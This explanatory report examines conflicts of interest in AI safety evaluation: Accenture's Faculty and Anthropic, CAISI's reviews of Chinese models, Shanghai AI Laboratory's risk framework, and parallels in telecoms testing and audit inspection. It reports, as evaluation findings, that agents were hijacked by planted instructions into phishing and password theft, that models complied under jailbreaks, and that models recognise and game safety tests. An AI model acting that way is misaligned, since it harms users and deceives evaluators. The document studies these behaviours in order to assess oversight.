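The open letter appeared on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* later pointed out that the joint business group was hard to reconcile with the letter's conditions. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. Such funding would remove Accenture's evaluation fee as a source of bias but leave the more troublesome joint business in place.

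Accenture's ties to OpenAI probably wouldn't make Faculty unfairly harsh on Anthropic. If a bad report led a bank to replace Claude with ChatGPT, Accenture could earn money by managing the switch, but it would also lose business from its Claude products. Accenture gains most if large companies trust AI in general enough to keep installing it, which gives it a reason to be lenient towards both developers.

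The risk of leaks is easier to see. Accenture doesn't train competing frontier models, so it couldn't directly use most of what Faculty learned about Anthropic's training methods. But OpenAI could, and Accenture's staff work closely with it. Accenture also advises companies on which AI to buy, so it could itself profit from commercial secrets, such as the next Claude model's release date or weaknesses.

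When Accenture announced that it was buying Faculty, it said that Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would become Accenture's chief technology officer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* still described him as Faculty's chief executive in October and quoted him as saying that independence and transparency were "critical". If he holds both jobs, he oversees the evaluators while helping to decide which AI products Accenture backs, which puts him on both sides of any barrier between the two. Accenture could instead give the evaluation work to someone who reports to an outside board.

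According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR keeps its embedded team at Anthropic apart even from colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic and Accenture haven't published similar details for Faculty. Accenture has about 779,000 employees, enough to keep its sales staff away from Faculty's work, but far fewer of them could run a second team of AI evaluators for OpenAI.

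Faculty may also have less freedom than an auditor to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic gives other evaluators more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic also reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports. A company can correct factual errors in a draft audit, but it has no right to approve the auditor's opinion. Sarbanes-Oxley also makes it illegal for executives to coerce or mislead an auditor to make the accounts misleading.

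A developer following the audit rules would have to choose between having Accenture as a business partner or as an evaluator. Anthropic could still use Accenture's knowledge of how companies use Claude by having Faculty supply evidence to an evaluator without business ties, which would reach its own verdict.

### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

Audit clients can usually find another firm, although the largest companies have few to choose from. Each of the four biggest firms employs hundreds of thousands of people, and smaller firms can audit most other companies. But AI developers depend on a handful of small evaluators, most of them nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A ban as strict as the SEC's could leave a developer with nobody qualified to test for a particular danger. That supports exceptions where expertise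 is scarce, such as in biological weapons, but general testing of models and safeguards doesn't obviously need a firm that also sells the developer's products.

Accountants can also lose their right to practise. The SEC accepts audits only from licensed accountants in good standing, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. This gives an accountant a strong reason to keep a client's secrets even when a leak would be hard to prove in court. AI evaluators have no licence to lose. A developer can threaten to sue them or stop working with them, but it could use either threat against honest critics as well as evaluators who are careless with its secrets.

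Developers also choose their own evaluators. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, so the executives whose work is under review can't pick a lenient firm themselves. An AI developer could let outside directors choose its evaluators without waiting for a law. Auditing also has shared accounting standards, which let another expert check whether an auditor's conclusion was reasonable. These would be harder to copy because embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet.

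Leaks are more dangerous in AI than in financial auditing because a rival can use the information sooner. Much of what a financial auditor learns soon becomes public, since companies publish their results within weeks of the end of the quarter. Knowledge of a new product or a planned takeover can stay valuable for longer, but a competitor usually needs time to respond. An AI developer could test a rival's better training method the same afternoon it learned of it. The confidentiality promises and separate teams that auditing firms usually rely on therefore give AI developers less protection, and a firm that works for two developers would need barriers in place before its staff see either one's information.

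## American and Chinese state bodies that test the other country's models

When a company releases a model for anyone to download, foreign governments can test it without the company's consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated several Chinese models this way. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has tested models from both countries. Each evaluator answers to a state that wants its own AI industry to lead, which ties it to rivals of the foreign developers it tests.

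### CAISI's mandate

CAISI is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By October 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it did the work described here as CAISI.

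CAISI's duties include supporting the industry it tests. When the centre took that name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI as industry's main contact in the government and as part of NIST's effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI must also assess the capabilities and adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.

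President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added a more political task to CAISI's work. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the plan's instruction to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The administration thus chose both the country whose models CAISI would examine and the fault it would look for.

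CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, according to NIST, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that CAISI could see everything the models could do.

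### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the model. CAISI did this instead of using DeepSeek's online service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The results therefore apply to a company that runs DeepSeek on its own machines, but may not apply to someone using DeepSeek's app.

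The measurements and the official presentation of them differ in places.

| Subject | What CAISI measured | How NIST or Lutnick presented it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, with smaller gaps elsewhere | "American AI dominates" |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance | DeepSeek lags in cost |
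| Security | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models | Relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" |
| Political answers | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives | A possible risk to US national security |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January | DeepSeek lags in adoption |

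The strongest of these findings is about security. CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. Moderate changes to the test could shrink a difference this large but would be unlikely to remove it.

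The cost finding depends on a single comparison, so it doesn't establish that American models in general cost less. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the cheaper American model as GPT-5 mini, the small version of OpenAI's best model. According to iHLS, CAISI matched models by performance, not size. This is sensible because a buyer wants to know what it costs to get a job done, and a model with a low price per word may need many more words to finish.

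The political test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so CAISI had good reason to expect slanted answers from Chinese models. But it reported no matching test of whether American models repeat their own government's misleading claims. The fourfold difference therefore measures how closely models follow the Chinese government's line, not political bias in general.

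Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", a description that went beyond anything CAISI measured. CAISI's scientists could have tested DeepSeek fairly and still had no control over how he described the results.

### Later evaluations

CAISI has since reported on four more Chinese models, the last of them with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Model | Published | Weak result | Strong result |
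|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Solved 56% of a set of software problems, against 67% for Claude Opus 4 | Scored 93% on a maths contest, against 92% for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Answered more sensitive biology questions than American models | Probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out |
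| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Gained the ability to run its own code on the target in none of 41 hacking tasks, against an average of 20 for the best American models | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of 10 attempts |

The strong results for Chinese models are evidence that CAISI's reports are not simply propaganda. The V4 Pro report reversed the 2025 finding on cost, which Lutnick's department had advertised. GLM-5.2 also did far better on security than earlier DeepSeek models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. For maths problems, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and the model scored 5–10% lower without it.

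CAISI sometimes describes Chinese models less favourably than their scores suggest. It called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and maths. Both models scored 40% on one hacking benchmark, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%. In the same report, CAISI found that Kimi repeated about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic.

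CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method from school testing, to estimate how far V4 Pro was behind. CAISI gave each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. It assumed that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. It then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

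CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

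By the same method, GLM-5.2 matched a model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking ability, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. An evaluator determined to show China falling behind would be unlikely to have published those figures.

### The choice of tests and comparison models

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests, and each had an interest in the result. CAISI says it finalized its list of tests before seeing the results. That would have prevented it from dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it could still have chosen the kinds of task at which Chinese models are usually weak.

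CAISI's published scores show how much the choice of tests matters. In a simple average across its five subject areas, which is cruder than CAISI's own method, Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 7.7 percentage points. Without the two non-public tests, one of abstract reasoning and one of translating software between programming languages, the lead falls to 4 points. Removing the hacking test as well reduces it to 0.6 points.

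CAISI gives each subject equal weight, so the abstract reasoning test, the only one in its subject, counted as much as three maths tests together. The hacking score was partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and calculated its results for the rest.

Including the harder tests is justified. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 both scored above 90% on every maths test, so those tests can't show which model is better, and the harder tests resemble the work that companies now give to AI agents. But a reader who mainly wants help with science or maths would be right to ignore the eight-month figure.

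*Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), from the Russian site takoekino.pro, reports that critics also complained that outsiders can't check the two non-public tests. It says the gaps were largest on those tests, but its example is the hacking test, which CAISI describes as public and on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points. Keeping questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them. CAISI could keep them secret and still allow an outside check by letting an evaluator from a third country run the tests.

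The same critics objected to the cost comparison, in which CAISI's filters for price and performance left only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was still cheaper on most of the tests, which makes the filtering look less suspicious. DeepSeek charged less than OpenAI for output and recently processed text, but more for new input, so the cheaper model varied with the task.

The Kimi K3 report is more open to criticism. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the main hacking benchmark, against an average of 76.2% for top American models that the evaluators didn't name. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' external safety filters. This is a fair way to measure what each country's best models can do, but the public can't use the American models without those filters.

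UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability came from a single benchmark. It also limited how much text the model could process in the simulated network attack, which penalizes a model that reasons at length. UK AISI has said that its comparisons probably underestimate open-weight models slightly. Underestimating Kimi K3 would make American developers look better by comparison and leave defenders less prepared for attacks that use it.

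### Comparing an open-weight model with an online service

Open-weight models come without the filters that companies such as OpenAI run around their models. In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left those filters on for the American models and added none to the Chinese ones. It therefore compared finished services with models that buyers are expected to build into their own products. A bank that downloads GLM-5.2, for example, can add its own filters.

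CAISI says it tested each model as users would get it. It also turned off the American models' filters when measuring capability so they wouldn't lower those scores. The comparison helps someone choose between Claude and a copy of GLM-5.2 without filters, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does.

CAISI adds that users can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, however well it resists jailbreaks. This danger is real, but it applies equally to OpenAI's gpt-oss and so isn't specific to Chinese models.

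### Whether outsiders got the same results

There is no public record of anyone reproducing a whole CAISI evaluation. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks on the same weights, but not the secret ones, and they can't easily obtain American models without filters. CAISI reproduced some of the scores that DeepSeek and Z.ai had published, which suggests that it was running their models properly. Scores can still change, even when the same evaluator repeats a test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the main hacking benchmark in one CAISI report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

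Outsiders using other tests agree that Chinese models are behind, but they disagree about how far. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September 2026 estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models trailed the best models by three to six months, and an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. These figures cover different models and dates, so they neither confirm nor refute CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro.

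Evaluators disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening while an index from the private tester Artificial Analysis showed it staying about the same. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the British institute had found open-weight models catching up in hacking during 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he had no commercial reason to exaggerate that finding.

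Chinese models came first in another test, run by the Israeli security company A Security. The company planted 14 weaknesses in each of several web applications and gave seven models the same leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses in every run, more than any of the Google, xAI and OpenAI models tested, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The American models included small, cheap ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and none came from Anthropic. Whoever runs a test, the choice of models to compare can change which one ranks first.

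### Who decides what CAISI publishes

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Trump had just signed an order for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

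CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July despite a pause on public reports. The reports described faults in two Chinese models, while most of what CAISI knew about unreleased American models stayed private. The public would therefore get a lopsided picture even if each report was accurate. Budd, a Republican, wanted CAISI to keep publishing because open findings help all researchers and also help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

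Although CAISI's published testing is lopsided, it does not include everything that could embarrass China. Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, and the reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain none. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing altogether, according to the Associated Press.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please American companies, which would be a danger even if every test of a Chinese model were fair.

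### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen have set up state-backed AI laboratories, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). One of the best known is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020. It develops the Intern models and tests how dangerous other developers' models are. Its conflict of interest is more direct than CAISI's, because it is a developer itself, while CAISI supports an industry.

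In July 2025 the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a study of Chinese and American models. It covers seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-copying, and collusion between AI systems. It uses two thresholds for each. A model below the "yellow line" is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses the "red line" should not be developed or released further.

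No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed in the green zone for self-copying and deception, although some reasoning models did not. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, because they were good at changing people's minds. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. An update in February 2026 used harder tests for five of the dangers.

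Unlike Lutnick's presentation of CAISI's work, the headline findings don't rank the two countries. They do reassure the public about the industry as a whole, which includes Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory also helped write the thresholds, with the Beijing organization Concordia AI, and a developer has a reason to set red lines that its own models won't reach.

The headline findings don't single out the laboratory's own models either. In a separate paper the same month, the laboratory reported that its SafeWork-R1 model scored about 47% better on safety benchmarks than the model it was built from, and that its safety was state-of-the-art compared with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory was grading its own model against its rivals' models, and it didn't place SafeWork-R1 in the zones it used for the other models. The original model came from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose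 models the laboratory also has an interest in judging favorably.

Neither country's testers can be sure that a model behaves normally during a test. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (June 2026) reported that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. This matters most for tests of deception, where a model that recognizes the test may simply behave well.

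China's government is also building its own safety benchmark, meant to address problems such as data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

### How access changes the conflict

CAISI doesn't need DeepSeek's permission to test an open-weight model. DeepSeek can't withdraw access after a harsh report or demand redactions, so CAISI has no reason to soften its findings. CAISI also has little to leak, because DeepSeek has already published the weights. CAISI runs the model on its own servers, so DeepSeek doesn't see the secret test questions.

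An American developer that disliked CAISI's findings could stop giving it unreleased models. CAISI, like METR, therefore has a reason to be lenient towards American developers, but not towards their Chinese competitors.

A Chinese evaluator would need the consent of OpenAI or Anthropic to test a closed model in the way CAISI can test DeepSeek's. Developers that fear leaks from METR are unlikely to give a rival state's laboratory a model with its safeguards removed. Such a model might also help that state's hackers. Even ordinary access is difficult, because OpenAI began blocking connections from China in July 2024 and Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies since September 2025.

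An evaluator with ordinary access sends every test question to the developer's servers and can test the model only with its filters on. Shanghai AI Laboratory could therefore underestimate how dangerous an American model is, even though it has political reasons to exaggerate the danger. CAISI is less likely to underestimate a Chinese open-weight model, because it can run the model without the developer's filters.

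Kimi K3 was briefly an exception. CAISI and its British partner published their report four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and said the model's hosting had limited which tests they could run. If Chinese developers kept their best weights private, CAISI would face the same obstacles as its Chinese counterparts.

### Officials' ties to developers

A state evaluator's leaders can also have personal ties to a developer. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who had invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic, became chair of the UK government's AI taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce later grew into the institute that tested Kimi K3 with CAISI. The institute also went on to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Hogarth had kept his stake in Anthropic, he would have had a reason to favour its models and be hard on OpenAI's.

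The government said Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building such models. Selling them wouldn't undo any friendships or opinions he formed as an investor, but no public evidence suggests that these affected any test.

The case of Collin Burns is harder to judge. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He lost the post within days. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department appointed Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead.

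Press reports gave Burns's ties to Anthropic as another reason for his departure. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes The Washington Post's unnamed sources, who said the White House had forced him out and that officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic. The company was in a bitter dispute with the administration after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also blames his ties to the company. These accounts agree, but they may all rely on the same few sources, and the government hasn't confirmed them.

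A recent job at Anthropic would have been a conflict of interest for someone overseeing tests of Claude and its competitors. The usual remedy is recusal, with a deputy handling anything that concerns Anthropic. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but none of these reports gives that as a reason for removing him. If the reports are right, the objection was more to Anthropic in particular than to ties with developers in general. His successor would then have had reason to think that a favourable finding about Anthropic could harm his own career.

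Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November. An acting head is easier to replace than a director with a fixed term, so the White House has less need to order the result it wants.

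## Testing and auditing between rival states outside AI

Governments dealt with testers and auditors tied to rival states in electronics, telecoms and accounting before the problem arose in AI. The United States has barred test laboratories with Chinese state owners and plans to bar all those in mainland China. Britain let the Chinese company Huawei own the centre that tested its equipment, but had British intelligence supervise the centre. In accounting, American inspectors check the work of Chinese audit firms under an agreement between the two governments.

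### The American rule on test laboratories

Phones, routers and most other devices that emit radio waves need approval before sale in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, relies on private laboratories to test them and private certification bodies to approve them. About 75% of certified devices were tested in laboratories in China, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), the order that restricted who may own test laboratories.

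The order cites the risks of both leaked secrets and biased testing. Laboratories receive confidential designs before a product goes on sale, so a hostile state that controlled a laboratory could collect secrets from many manufacturers. It could also have the laboratory overlook faults or alter results to get compromised equipment into American networks. The FCC worried that a rival's laboratory would be too lenient, because the rival's own companies make much of the equipment.

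A Chinese industry association objected that the system had worked without any security incident. The FCC replied that its rule was a proactive measure and cited no proven case. Its follow-up order, also titled *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), cites a book that describes Apple executives as shocked by how quickly Huawei and other Chinese companies imitated the iPhone X. But this was in April 2018, when anyone could buy the phone and copy it, so the story isn't evidence that a laboratory leaked anything.

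The 2025 rule bars any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body if a "prohibited entity" holds 10% or more of its shares or votes, or controls or directs it in some other way. Prohibited entities include the governments of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and companies on several federal lists, such as the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Laboratories must certify that they have no such tie and report every owner with a stake of at least 5%. A laboratory that gives a false answer loses its recognition.

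Another trade group proposed disclosure instead of exclusion. The FCC replied that disclosure wouldn't necessarily keep a dangerous owner out, and that officials would have to investigate each laboratory's ownership while manufacturers waited for the outcome. A fixed threshold is quicker to apply and easier to predict, but it treats harmless and dangerous 10% stakes alike.

The FCC began proceedings against seven laboratories in September 2025. Five of them asked it to reconsider, and one said that a German company controlled it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025). Even if so, a 10% Chinese state stake would have been enough to exclude it. By the end of April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to get it, including joint ventures between a Chinese state inspection company and two Western testing firms, UL and TÜV Rheinland.

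The ownership rule left most of the testing in China, because privately owned Chinese laboratories could continue. On 29 October 2026, the FCC therefore voted to recognize only laboratories in the United States and in places that have agreed to accept American testing on similar terms. The Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) reports that 82.3% of testing in the previous year took place in China. The restriction takes effect on 1 December 2028.

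Under the later rule, a laboratory's eligibility depends on its location instead of its ownership. Hong Kong is an acceptable location, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026), although the 2025 rule treats its government as part of a foreign adversary. A privately owned laboratory in Hong Kong could therefore keep testing American phones, while one across the border in Shenzhen with the same owner could not. This distinction makes sense as a way to win equal treatment for American laboratories, but makes less sense as a way to keep secrets from the Chinese government.

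Existing approvals stay valid, so the FCC evidently doesn't think that being in China makes a laboratory's past results worthless. The clearest evidence of bad testing has nothing to do with state ownership. A laboratory in Dongguan admitted to the FCC that it had copied data from one report to another. In July 2026 the FCC accused another, Shenzhen STS, of using the same data for at least 40 unrelated approvals. A smartphone, a car diagnostic system and a pair of wireless earbuds shared one test report, according to Mondaq's *FCC Launches First National Security Drone Revocation Proceeding, Separately Targets Test Lab* (2026). The laboratory blamed templates that its staff had reused without editing. Repeating a sample of the tests might catch copied data, which an ownership rule wouldn't.

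Excluding laboratories is also expensive. Basic testing reportedly costs $400 to $1,300 in China and $3,000 to $4,000 in the United States, as Thubron wrote in *The FCC wants to ban Chinese labs from certifying electronics*. Laboratories in places that don't meet the new rule test about five in every six devices. If the total number of devices stayed the same, the remaining laboratories would have to test six times as many by the end of 2028.

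China's commerce ministry called on the FCC to revoke the rule and threatened countermeasures. It said it had repeatedly offered to negotiate mutual recognition but the United States had shown little interest, according to *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. A mutual recognition agreement would let Chinese laboratories qualify by location, but those with Chinese state owners would still fail the 2025 rule.

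### The centre that Huawei owned

British phone companies began using Huawei's equipment in the 2000s. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. Huawei owned and funded the centre, whose staff examined the company's products and source code for weaknesses that a spy or criminal could use. Huawei had an obvious interest in mild findings, and in 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself.

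The government kept the centre under Huawei's ownership but added an oversight board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, came to chair it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government and the telecoms industry. The board published its annual reports to the prime minister's National Security Adviser.

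According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), all staff at the centre needed Developed Vetting, the security clearance that members of Britain's intelligence services must have. The NCSC sponsored their applications, which typically took six months, and colleagues escorted new recruits in the meantime. The centre had 39 employees at the end of 2020 and wrote 30 reports that year, mostly on single products.

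The NCSC also had the final say over which products the centre examined, so Huawei couldn't steer the centre towards the best ones. But the board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice in practice during 2020, and insisted that no contract or negotiation should limit it.

Every year EY audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. Its audit for 2020 made four observations, one of them about a delay in issuing the letter that gave the centre its authority for the next year. The board still concluded that the safeguards had worked. The NCSC separately reviewed the quality of the centre's technical work.

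The published findings became much harsher over time. In its 2016 annual report, the HCSEC Oversight Board said that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In its report on 2017–18, the board said it could give "only limited assurance" of this because the centre's work had exposed new problems. In March 2019 it reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). A year later the board found only limited progress, and in 2021 it reported no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products, although Huawei had fixed some specific faults.

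A body that belongs to the company it tests can produce evidence against its owner. The 2021 report is especially strong evidence of this because the board, whose deputy chair worked for Huawei, approved it unanimously. The centre's employees supplied the technical evidence, but the board, led by a British official, decided what to tell the public. If the centre's 39 employees had reported only to Huawei, the public might never have learned of the defects.

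Huawei also had a commercial reason to tolerate bad reports. It wanted to sell to British phone companies, and closing the centre after a harsh report would have confirmed its critics' suspicions. An AI developer that can sell its models without any outside evaluation has less to lose by closing such a centre.

British officials could have been biased too, since the United States was pressing its allies to exclude Huawei. But the board didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. This counts against bias, because Huawei's opponents in Washington wanted the opposite conclusion.

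Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors", or hidden ways in. This overstated the finding, because blaming poor engineering for the known faults doesn't rule out a backdoor that nobody has found. The centre had also struggled to confirm that the source code it inspected matched the software running in British networks, a check known as binary equivalence. Without this check, Huawei could in principle have shown the inspectors one program and installed another. The 2021 report describes progress on this problem.

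The centre was better at finding faults than at getting Huawei to fix their causes. In July 2020, Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The decision came after new American sanctions cut Huawei off from much of its chip supply, and was not a direct result of the centre's findings. The NCSC thought the replacement parts would make the equipment too hard to assess.

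The arrangement gave Huawei some protection against commercial leaks, because the people reading its source code worked for its own subsidiary rather than a competitor such as Ericsson. It gave less protection against the British state. GCHQ spies abroad as well as defending British networks, and it could use an unpublished weakness in Huawei's equipment to spy in other countries where that equipment is installed. No public evidence shows that GCHQ used the centre's findings this way, but a foreign company accepting such an arrangement would have to consider the risk.

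### American inspections of Chinese audit firms

An audit firm keeps working papers that record what it checked and why it accepted the company's figures. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the papers of firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. For years China refused to allow full inspections, arguing that the papers could contain state secrets. Chinese rules from 2009 required the papers to stay in the country.

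The objection had some merit. An auditor of a state oil company may see geological data, and an auditor of a phone company may see records of its customers' activity. But the same secrecy could hide fraud. In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, listed on Nasdaq, admitted that staff had invented about $300 million in sales.

In December 2020 the United States adopted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later shortened to two. Around 200 Chinese companies faced possible removal from American exchanges, according to Greenberg Traurig's *US, China Agree on Protocol for American Accounting Regulators*.

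The two countries signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) called it the most detailed the PCAOB had reached with China. The agreement let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials. Inspectors could also see complete working papers and interview the staff who had done the audits. They could read but not copy some sensitive material, such as personal data.

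The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, was cautious and said that the agreement granted complete access "on paper", as *China-Based Companies* (2022) reported. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB announced that it had received full access. The following May, it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined. These findings are good evidence that the access was real, since inspectors who saw only selected papers would probably have found fewer problems.

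The agreement may have been easier to reach because some of the most sensitive companies were leaving. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but leaving also meant that the PCAOB could not inspect their future audits.

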